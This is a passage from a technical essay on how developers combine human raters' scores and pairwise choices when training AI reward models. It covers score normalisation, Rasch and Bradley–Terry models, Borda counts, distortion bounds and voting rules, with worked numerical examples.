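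With only two answers, every rater who isn't indifferent ends up with scores of 1 and −1, so standardising gives a majority vote, as relative utilitarianism does. More answers would help somewhat. If Karim also scored other answers 10 and 90, raising his standard deviation to 30, his gap between A and B would shrink to 0.07 after standardising. We would then know that he cares little about this pair compared with other pairs, but not whether he cares less than Ruth does about AI answers in general.

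Standardising scores can also erase real differences in quality when each rater scores only a few items. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates a conference at which each reviewer scores three papers. Suppose one reviewer happens to receive papers of quality 7, 8 and 9, and another receives papers of quality 1, 2 and 3. Standardising gives both batches the same three scores, so the best of the weak papers ties with the best of the strong ones. John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful", as quoted in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018).

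*ReasonEdit* converted scores to percentiles because scores from 1 to 5 are too coarse and uneven for standardising to work well. A score's percentile is the share of the rater's scores at or below it, with an adjustment for ties. This conversion keeps each rater's ranking, but makes the gap between two scores depend on how many of the rater's other scores lie near them. It also assumes that everyone's judgements have the same distribution, whereas standardising assumes only that they have the same average and spread.

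### Estimating offsets

A more cautious correction removes only the offset. The simplest model is

*s* = *q* + *a* + error

where *q* is the quality of the answer and *a* is the rater's offset. A computer can estimate both by least squares, as long as raters share enough answers to link everyone together. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) lists several earlier models of reviewers that have only an offset, and others that add a unit factor.

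*CompanionBench* (2026), which uses language models to judge AI models as emotional companions, shows how much an offset can matter. In English, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave scores 0.477 above the overall average, GPT-5.1 gave scores 0.008 below it and Claude Opus 4.8 gave scores 0.469 below it. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the model under test, the comparison left out the judge from its own company, which was also the strictest. The other two judges gave it 8.538 and 8.320, an average of 8.43, which ranked it first. Subtracting their offsets lowers the average to 8.19 and moves it to third.

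### Rasch models

Many rating scales offer only a few ordered options, and a Rasch model, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, describes the chance that a rater picks each one. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied such models to ratings of hate speech. They used a collection of 50,070 social media comments, on which 11,143 people had answered ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or dehumanizing. They then put the same questions to language models. For any two neighbouring options *k* − 1 and *k*, their basic model is

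log(chance of *k* ÷ chance of *k* − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on that question, α is the severity of the rater and τ is the threshold for option *k*. A severe rater, in this model, needs more convincing that a comment is hateful.

All nine of the main language models were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. In a wider group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52). Severity also depended on the format. Reversing the order of the questions cut the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring options by a factor of 1.84.

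A single severity for each model also missed variation across questions and targeted groups. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether models were stricter or more lenient than their overall severity predicted, and found significant departures in 30 of 90 combinations of model and question and in 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group. All nine models, for example, rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted. Subtracting one offset from all of a rater's scores would not remove these differences.

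The formula lets raters differ in severity but not in unit. If one comment's θ is 2 higher than another's, the left side of the equation is 2 higher for every rater, because α cancels and nothing multiplies θ. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a formula of the same kind to people and AI models that rated summaries. Researchers in the Rasch tradition impose this restriction deliberately. They treat poor fit as a sign of trouble with the questions or the raters, not as a reason to add parameters. But a developer can't use the model to find out whether raters' units differ, because it assumes they are equal.

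*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) uses a more general formula, which multiplies the difference between θ and the other terms by a slope that can vary between raters. A rater with a steep slope moves quickly from low options to high ones as θ rises. The slope depends on more than the rater's unit, because a rater who makes fewer random errors also has a steeper slope.

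Their model also includes a term, which they call a bias, for how a particular rater departs from the general view of a particular subject. The name makes sense when doctors judge how ill a patient is. But if Karim scores a chatbot's answer highly because he likes short answers, the term would treat his preference as bias and remove it from the estimate of the answer's quality. Rasch models, like the simpler offset models, estimate one value of θ or *q* that holds for everyone, whereas a developer who adds preferences needs a separate utility for each person.

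The difference matters even when we know every rater's offset and unit factor exactly. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* gives the best estimate of a paper's quality in that case, which in the notation used here is

Σ *b*(*s* − *a*) ÷ Σ *b*²

Suppose a wide scorer with a factor of 2 gives a paper 14, a narrow scorer with a factor of 1 gives it 4, and both have an offset of zero. Their scores imply qualities of 7 and 4, and the formula gives (2 × 14 + 1 × 4) ÷ (4 + 1) = 6.4. The wide scorer counts four times as much as the narrow one. That is right for estimates, because a one-point error in a wide scorer's score is a smaller error in quality. If 7 and 4 were two people's utilities, the plain average of 5.5 would be fair, because nobody should get four times the weight for using more of the scale.

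### A slope and an offset for each person

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated both an offset and a slope for 1,394 of the people in the PRISM data. Since everyone in PRISM scored different answers, he used a reward model trained on the pooled data as the common yardstick:

score = slope × predicted reward + offset + error

Estimates from only a few scores are unreliable, so he pulled each person's slope and offset towards the average for everyone. A person's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is the true variation between people and *V* is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. The method starts to do better than a single line fitted to everyone once a person has given about five scores.

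The correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%. The correction did not change each person's ranking of answers, so the share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3%. Predictions improved for 72% of people and got worse for 28%. Raj warns that people with few scores are pulled most strongly towards the average, which could work against minorities if they have given fewer scores.

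Raj attributes most of the variation in these slopes to differences in people's values, not to noise in their ratings, so dividing each person's scores by their slope would not reliably give a common unit. Suppose the reward model has learned that most people like long answers. Karim likes short ones and uses the whole scale, so his scores hardly rise with the predicted reward and his slope is close to zero. Dividing by that slope would inflate his scores enormously, even though he uses the scale in an ordinary way.

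### Reference answers and calibration questions

Reference answers avoid this problem by giving every rater the same two fixed points. Their main statistical weakness is that raters' scores for the references also contain errors. Suppose each reference score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between the two scores then has an error of about 7 points. That is 8% of the unit for Ruth, who places the references 90 points apart, and 35% for Karim, who places them 20 points apart. The correction is therefore least reliable for raters who use a narrow range, whose scores it changes most. Repeating the references or adding more of them reduces the error.

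Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested a version of this idea on 12 language models that graded 2,377 school essays. The models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but on a scale from 0 to 1,000 the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Using 30 to 100 essays with known human scores was enough to remove most of the error that the method could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly placed below a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. The models still disagreed about particular essays. One model's scores shifted by 133 points in a new version, so a developer would have to repeat the correction after every update.

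The human scores worked as a standard because the models were supposed to reproduce them. When scores express preferences, a reference answer gives raters a common unit only if it is worth the same to all of them, and adding more reference answers can't establish that.

The first table's formula for calibration questions turns Ruth's earlier score of 94 for the darkest circle into 60 + (94 − 60 − 8) ÷ 1.3 = 80, the average person's score. Karim's 74 becomes 60 + (74 − 60) ÷ 0.7, which is also 80. But the formula divides by an estimated stretcher, and if Karim's estimate were too low by 0.27, the typical error with 18 calibration questions, his corrected score would be 93 instead of 80. The correction also assumes that people use the scale the same way for chatbot answers as for circles, although scale use partly depends on the topic.

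### Money as a unit

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) replaced scores with dollar amounts. They showed raters two answers to the same prompt and asked for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better one. They argue that a dollar has a meaning that a point on a rating scale lacks, since $5 is five times $1. When preferences are measured in dollars, a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt can rank above a model that makes small improvements to style on two others, even though it wins only one of the three comparisons.

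The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements from five raters, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers. Only one rater judged each item in the training data. For some judgements, the researchers set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asked how much other improvements were worth in comparison. They included judgements made with and without this reference in the data.

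They compared training on these amounts with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on which answer won, without a separate reward model. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 91.7% and DPO in 33.3%.

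The results were more mixed when they trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the full data.

| Measure | DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the same answer as the rater | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount offered | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on the raters' dollar amounts made the model focus on large improvements at the expense of style, as the researchers intended. This is good evidence that raters can report how much one improvement matters compared with another, but it doesn't test whether a dollar from one rater means as much as a dollar from another.

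Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's dollar amounts by that rater's standard deviation, so a dollar from one rater doesn't necessarily count the same as a dollar from another. If Ruth offers $20, $10 and $5 for three improvements and Karim offers $2, $1 and $0.50, their corrected amounts are identical. The dollar therefore no longer serves as a common unit between raters, and the comparison relies on the same assumption of equal spread that standardised scores require.

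They justify the division with a theorem showing that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which model is best. But the theorem covers multiplying one preference by one constant, and dividing by a different number for each rater changes how much each rater's judgements count relative to the others'. The division is still reasonable for their purpose because, as they say in a footnote, they are trying to optimize the developer's preference and "are not facing a social choice problem". If all five raters are estimating what the developer wants, and have received similar mixtures of items, differences in the size of their offers are mostly noise. The division would need a moral defence if the five were instead users whose interests the developer wanted to add.

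A dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, which is a problem if a developer adds raters' dollar amounts without adjusting them. Whitfill and Slocum instead assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, which means that an extra dollar adds the same utility however much someone already has. Suppose Ruth earns $20,000 a year and would pay $2 for answer A, while Karim earns $200,000 and would pay $10 for answer B. Without adjustment, B wins by $8. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, each of Ruth's dollars is worth ten of Karim's, so A wins by $20 to $10 in Karim's dollars.

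Dividing each person's offers by their standard deviation removes the effect of income, but it also removes any real difference in how much Ruth and Karim care. Weighting the offers by income keeps that difference, but the developer must first decide how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. That decision requires comparing utility between people, and the dollar offers were supposed to provide that comparison.

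### Scores on arbitrary scales

All these corrections can fail if raters' scales aren't close to linear. Wang and Shah consider the case where each reviewer's scale may have any shape, as long as better items get higher scores. They prove that the scores can still provide useful information beyond the rankings, contrary to what many researchers had believed.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, there are two items and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides who scores which item. Each reviewer scores only one item, so a rule that relies on rankings can only guess. Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better, because if the second reviewer always scores higher than the first, that rule picks whichever item the second reviewer was given. Wang and Shah prove that no rule without a random element beats guessing for all possible scales.

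Their own rule usually chooses the item with the higher score. If the scores differ by *d*, it chooses that item with probability ½(1 + *w*), where *w* rises with *d*, for example *w* = *d*/(1 + *d*). Suppose A has a true quality of 0.8 and B has 0.3. The first reviewer reports the true quality and the second adds 1 to it.

| Assignment | A's score | B's score | A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
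| First reviewer scores A, second scores B | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 33% |
| Second reviewer scores A, first scores B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 80% |

The coin makes the two assignments equally likely, so the rule chooses A about 57% of the time. The rule always beats guessing because A's two leads have a positive sum. That sum equals the first reviewer's score for A minus the same reviewer's score for B, plus the same difference for the second reviewer. Both differences are positive because both reviewers would score the better item higher. So if one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger in size, and the rule is more likely to choose the higher-scoring item when the lead is larger.

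The theorem doesn't specify how large the advantage is. If both reviewers' scores were a thousandth of the size, the rule would be right about 50.02% of the time. When reviewers are perfectly calibrated, choosing the higher score is always right, but in Wang and Shah's simulation their rule removed only about a quarter of the errors that guessing makes. They also extend the rule to longer lists, in which each reviewer scores a randomly chosen pair. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, the extended rule is more likely to recover the whole order than any rule that uses only rankings.

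None of this justifies adding scores. Wang and Shah also prove that when separate groups score A and B, comparing average scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, however many reviewers there are. More importantly, they assume a true order that every reviewer's scores would follow. Suppose instead that Ruth would score A 40 points above B and Karim would score it 15 points below. A's leads of 40 and −15 add up to 25, so the rule favours A. Stretching Karim's scale by a factor of three changes the total to −5, so the rule favours B, although neither person's preferences have changed.

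## Comparing strength of preference through pairwise choices

When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, their offsets and unit factors don't affect the data. Ruth will choose the answer she prefers whether she would have scored it 80 or 55. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such comparisons also remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into statistical models of choice. But a single choice doesn't show how much Ruth cares. Developers infer that from how often people choose each answer, which requires its own assumption about comparability, because people who care equally may differ in how consistently they choose.

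### The unit in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model links choices to utilities with the formula

chance of choosing A over B = *F*(*u*(A) − *u*(B)), where *F*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

| *u*(A) − *u*(B) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

The formula follows if a rater's impression of each answer is its utility plus a random error, the rater chooses the answer with the better impression, and the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. We can also use the formula to calculate the difference in utility from the rater's choices. If Ruth chooses A in 88 of 100 tries, the difference is ln(88/12), or about 2.

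Adding a constant to all of Ruth's utilities changes nothing, so her zero is free, as *ResponseRank* notes. Her unit looks fixed, since a difference of 1 always means a 73% chance, but the formula fixes it only by assuming that her errors have a standard size. If we drop that assumption, the chance becomes

*F*(*k* × (*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

where *k* is her sensitivity, which is high if her errors are small. Her choices reveal only *k* times her utilities. Doubling her utilities and halving *k* leaves every chance the same, however many comparisons she makes. The model therefore measures Ruth's utilities in units of Ruth's own randomness, and Karim's in units of his.

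Suppose Ruth chooses A over B 88% of the time and Karim chooses B over A 73% of the time. As before, *D* is a person's utility for A minus their utility for B.

| | Ruth's *k* | Ruth's *D* | Karim's *k* | Karim's *D* | Sum of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivities | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unequal sensitivities | 1 | 2 | ⅓ | −3 | −1 |

Both rows produce the same choices, but A is better in the top row and B is better in the bottom one. Sensitivity causes the same problem here as the unit factor *b* did with scores.

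Karim might have a low sensitivity because he reads quickly or rates answers late at night. He might also be torn between the answers. Flanigan and Si (2026) illustrate this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* with choices about what a runaway trolley should spare. Someone may choose at random between an old sandwich and a plastic bag because neither matters, and just as erratically between their mother and 1,000 people because both matter enormously. If the choices split evenly in both cases, the Bradley–Terry model gives a difference of zero in both.

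The model can also mismeasure strength of preference when nearly all raters agree. Suppose 99% of raters choose a correctly spelled answer over one with a spelling mistake, and 99% choose a safe dose over a dangerous one. The model then gives both improvements a value of 4.6. Whitfill and Slocum object to the model for this reason, and in their experiments it predicted raters' directly stated valuations poorly. They add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so nobody observes how often a given rater would choose each answer.

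Researchers who allow for different tastes usually still assume that all raters have the same sensitivity. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, gives each rater separate utilities but draws everyone's errors from a distribution of the same size. When all raters have the same utilities, a mistake about their shared sensitivity is easy to correct. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that in direct preference optimization only the ratio between a training setting and the size of the errors matters, so a developer can adjust the setting to compensate. But one setting can't compensate for differences in sensitivity between raters.

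Some models give each rater a separate sensitivity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version in which the sensitivity can be negative, for raters who systematically choose the worse answer. The model can compare raters' sensitivities because it assumes that everyone has the same utilities, much as calibration questions assume the same true answer for everyone. This assumption makes sense for finding careless or malicious raters. But if most people like long answers and Karim likes short ones, the model will treat him as reporting everything backwards and count his choices of short answers as evidence for long ones.

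### One reward for people who disagree

A standard reward model pools everyone's choices, just as it pools scores. For a single pair of answers, the fitted difference in reward is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of all choices that went to the first answer.

Aouad and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from an answer, compared with an alternative, and the other 30% lose 3 units. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the alternative is better. But the answer wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6% of comparisons, and the fitted reward is ln(0.526/0.474), or about +0.1. If the minority lost 1,000 units, the average would fall to about −299, but the reward would still be positive, because the minority already rejects the answer about 95% of the time and can't reject it much more often.

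*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students about college admissions. Most of its users are too well off to need the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, and slightly prefer other content. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which badly hurts the few students who depend on it.

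Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the reward has the wrong sign depends on the assumption that everyone's choices are equally sensitive to differences in utility. The same choices could also come from a minority who choose three times as consistently and lose only 1 unit.

| | Share | Chance of choosing the answer | Gain if sensitivities are equal | Gain if the minority is three times as sensitive |
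|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Minority | 30% | 4.7% | −3 | −1 |
| Average | | 52.6% | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In the last column, the positive reward is correct. The comparisons alone can't tell us which column is true.

When all the differences are small, pooled choices behave like a sum of scores. *F*(*t*) is then close to ½ + *t*/4, so the share of wins is about ½ + E[*k*·*D*]/4. This is the formula for average scores with *k* in place of *b*, and the same covariance can reverse the result. When the differences are large, pooled choices behave like a majority vote, because nearly everyone chooses their favourite every time. Even the most sensitive rater has only one vote per comparison, which limits how much damage an unusual rater can do. In a sum of scores, someone who scores very widely can outweigh dozens of others.

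Aouad and colleagues describe the effect for a reward model that covers many pairs. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the differences between answers' features follow a bell curve. The fitted reward then points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pairs, where *p* is that person's chance of choosing the first answer. This quantity is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.20 at 73% and 0.05 at 95%, so people who choose more consistently get less weight.

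They conclude that in the limit the model ignores those who care most. I think this overstates their result. The weight on a preference shrinks as the preference gets stronger, but the product of the two levels off instead of falling to zero. Suppose the difference in utility between two answers is typically about 1 for Karim and 10 for Ruth. By their formula, Ruth has about 1.9 times as much influence on the fitted reward as Karim, even though her preference is ten times as strong.

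### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a replacement called the sign estimator. It selects the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most individual choices, regardless of the size of the differences in reward. It doesn't require information about who made each choice, so a developer can use it by changing only the formula that the reward model is trained to minimize.

The method relies on symmetry, meaning that for every person whose utilities lie some distance above the population average, another person's lie equally far below it. If two answers have the same average utility, these opposites cancel and each answer wins half the comparisons. Raising one answer's average raises its share above half. The answer with the higher average utility therefore always wins a majority of comparisons, and the sign estimator ranks the two correctly. The standard method can still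 get the ranking wrong under symmetry, because its uneven weights can distort a reward function that has to cover many pairs at once.

The 70–30 example isn't symmetric, because the majority is 1.2 units above the average and the minority is 2.8 below it. The worse answer wins 52.6% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator chooses it too. Differences in raters' sensitivity don't matter if they are unrelated to taste, because the argument then holds separately at each level of sensitivity. They can matter if people on one side choose more consistently.

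To test the method, Aouad and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini survey answers from 200 real people and asked it, for 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, how likely each person would be to prefer one to the other. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth. The standard method disagreed with that average on about 12% of pairs and the sign estimator on about 8%. When the researchers increased the variance in people's utilities twelvefold, the figures were 18% and 11%. These results are encouraging because the simulated population wasn't built to be symmetric. But the researchers assumed a common unit when they converted every simulated person's probabilities into utilities with the same sensitivity, so the results aren't evidence that people share one.

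### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the standard method follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. For a reward model, an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another randomly drawn answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, the fitted rewards rank answers in the order of their Borda scores.

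Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting raises or lowers an answer's reward until the share of wins that the model predicts for it matches the share it actually gets. So if *r* is the reward,

Borda score of A = average of *F*(*r*(A) − *r*(rival)) over all rivals

The right-hand side rises with *r*(A), so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on tournaments. A reward model fitted to scores by least squares estimates the average score of each answer, which, unlike a Borda score, doesn't depend on the other answers.

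*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using an example in which the raters are split evenly between two types.

| | First type's utility | Second type's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average, and also the highest Borda score if answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers that raters see and the others are equally common. If answer 3's share rises to 4%, answer 1 overtakes answer 2. Answer 1 beats answer 3 in 57% of comparisons, while answer 2 beats answer 3 in only 52%, so more comparisons with answer 3 raise answer 1's Borda score relative to answer 2's. A model that writes many near-copies of one answer can shift the ranking in the same way.

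When tastes differ, raters' sensitivity can affect which answer wins even if they are all equally sensitive. If the three answers are equally common, answer 1 ranks above answer 2, but halving every rater's sensitivity puts answer 2 ahead.

Borda scores can also favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries average 1⅓ and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one narrowly wins, with about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. Some people would welcome that result because nobody gets their worst option, but a developer who wants to maximize average utility should not.

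The theorem assumes that every answer can have its own reward. In practice, one set of parameters determines all the rewards, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can violate even the Pareto principle. If the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best overall fit sometimes ranks answer B above answer A even though every rater prefers A.

### How much average utility can be lost

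No method can reliably recover average utility from one anonymous comparison per person, because populations with different averages can produce identical data. In the 70–30 example, the answer wins 52.6% of comparisons and the average gain is −0.2. If everyone instead gained about 0.1, the answer would win the same 52.6%, but the average gain would be positive.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can get. They define a training method's distortion as the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility they could have had. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same sensitivity *k*. No method that uses one comparison per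 person can then guarantee a distortion below

(*k*/2) × (1 + e^(−*k*))/(1 − e^(−*k*))

If people choose their worst possible answer over their best 1% of the time, *k* is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

Their proof uses a population in which every answer has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. With *k* = 4.6, suppose 18.7% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. A's average utility is 0.187 and the others' is 0.081, but no method can distinguish A from the others using these comparisons.

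Nash learning from human feedback, the best-known alternative to standard training, looks for a model whose answers would win at least half the comparisons against those of any rival model, rather than using a single reward. If one answer beats every other by majority, the model always gives it. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model chooses among them at random. For a single prompt, this method is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses an option at random with carefully set probabilities.

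Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. The model it produces at least ties in pairwise comparisons with the model that has the highest average utility, and a tie limits how far apart their average utilities can be. When *k* is 4.6, the chance of winning rises at a rate of 1.15 per unit of utility near a tie, where the curve is steepest, but by only 0.49 in total as the difference in utility goes from 0 to 1. The ratio of these numbers is the bound of 2.34.

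| Method | If training can choose any answers | If the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About *k*/2 | About *k*/2 |
| Standard training | At least about *k*, and at most a multiple of *k*² | Can grow exponentially with *k* |

The entries apply to large *k*. Developers normally penalize a model for moving far from the original, so the last column is closer to practice. Standard training does badly in that setting if raters mostly compare two answers with a third that the original model hardly ever gives. The fitted rewards then reflect how each answer does against the third, but the trained model still has to choose mainly between the first two. If the choice of pairs is even more lopsided, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit.

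These are worst cases, and Nash learning doesn't recover average utility either. When there are only two answers, it picks the one most raters prefer, so it gets the 70–30 example wrong.

The bounds also depend on how we compare utilities between people. In the coin-toss population, suppose the majority value the other answers at 1 instead of 0.1 but have a sensitivity of 0.46 instead of 4.6. Their choices stay the same, but the other answers now average 0.813, so A goes from the best choice to the worst. The zero point matters too, because distortion is a ratio. If we added 1 to every utility in the original population, the ratio of 0.187 to 0.081 would become 1.187 to 1.081, and the share of average utility lost would fall from more than half to less than a tenth.

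### Asking the same person again

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) avoid the impossibility by asking each person to compare the same two models on the same task several times. In the 70–30 example, repeated questions would show that some people choose the answer 73% of the time and others 5%. The developer could then convert each person's frequency into a utility difference before averaging, which gives the correct −0.2 if sensitivities are equal.

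Estimates for each person are poor when there are few repeats. If someone picks a model in *w* of *d* comparisons, the obvious estimate is ln(*w*/(*d* − *w*))/*k*, which is infinite when they pick the model every time. Limiting estimates to the possible range makes them finite but biases the average. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithms with sums *H*ₙ = 1 + ½ + … + 1/*n*, with *H*₀ = 0. Four wins out of five then give (*H*₄ − *H*₁)/*k*, or about 1.08/*k*, and five out of five give about 2.28/*k*. Each estimate is still inexact, but the bias in their average shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats increases.

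The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Each time the gap shrinks tenfold, the developer needs the same number of extra repeats, whereas cutting off the estimates would multiply the number of repeats by about a hundred. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. The developer also needs many more people as the gap shrinks.

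They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that repeated choices are independent and that everyone has the same known sensitivity. Independence is doubtful, since Ruth will probably remember her earlier choice and repeat it. Repeated choices may also be hard to collect. In a dataset they cite from LM Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

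The assumption about sensitivity is more basic. Repeated choices keep strong preferences from counting too little, but they reveal only *k*·*D* for each person, not *D*. In the table for the 70–30 example, both columns predict the same repeated choices from each person, so the developer still couldn't tell whether the average is −0.2 or 0.4. Shirali and colleagues call the plain average reward across types of user the natural target because any other weights would count people unequally, but that reason holds only if the rewards already have a common unit.

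Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to choose as another possible source of information. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, but a developer would then have to decide whether a two-second choice by Ruth indicates as strong a preference as a two-second choice by Karim.

### Guarantees for groups

A model with low distortion for the whole population can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to chatbots that have some information about their users, such as their settings or saved instructions. The developer lists the groups, which may overlap, in advance. Training a separate model for each group wouldn't work, because a nurse who is also a student belongs to two groups but can get only one answer.

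Their method learns from one comparison per person and combines what it learns about all the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, it meets Gölz and colleagues' best possible bound for every group at once, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

Brodkey and colleagues first prove that, within each group, no fixed mix of answers would win many more than half its comparisons against the model. This step needs no assumptions about utilities or sensitivities. They then derive a guarantee about average utility by assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same sensitivity.

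The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. A common unit then matters little, because that answer is best for each person who favours it, however we measure their gains.

In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the method reduced the average distortion of the worst-served group from 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues simulated the comparisons from the ratings and used other ratings to measure utility. They therefore treated a point from one coffee drinker as equal to a point from another.

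## Ways of combining ratings that do not require equal units

A developer who doubts that raters share a unit could use a rule other than adding their scores. To compare the main alternatives, suppose we somehow know what three answers are worth to Ruth, Karim and Mei in a common unit, where an answer worth 0 is as good as no answer.

| | Ruth | Karim | Mei | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
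| Answer A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 30 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 120 |
| Answer C | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 140 |

A wins a majority vote against either rival, B has the highest sum, and C has both the highest minimum and the highest product. Real developers don't know whether their numbers have the right units and zero points. The next table shows which answer wins when we change the numbers without changing anyone's preferences.

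| Change | Majority vote | Highest sum | Highest minimum | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C | C |
| Divide Mei's numbers by 10 | A | A | B | C |
| Add 20 to Mei's numbers | A | B | A | A |
| Add 10 to everyone's numbers | A | B | C | B |

### Voting

Voting rules use only rankings, so changing the unit or zero point of someone's ratings can't affect the result. But they also ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. When A beats B by two votes to one, Ruth and Karim gain 2 units each and Mei loses 9, and the margin would be the same if A were dangerous to her.

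Developers already use voting rules, sometimes without intending to. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before training the reward model. The resulting ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. Training on everyone's separate choices follows the Borda count instead, which can produce a different winner. Suppose three people rank X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above Z above X. X beats both other answers by majority vote, but Y has the higher Borda score, however strongly the first three people prefer X. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the Borda count's tendency to favour compromises is one reason some models' answers feel like a "safe average".

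Ignoring intensity does remove the reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove this for two systems: holding a separate vote on each choice the model faces, and drawing one person at random and following that person's preferences. In the example, the draw would select A two times in three and B one time in three, which raises Mei's expected utility from 1 to 4. But she would have the same chance of getting B if she hardly cared.

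### The worst-off rater

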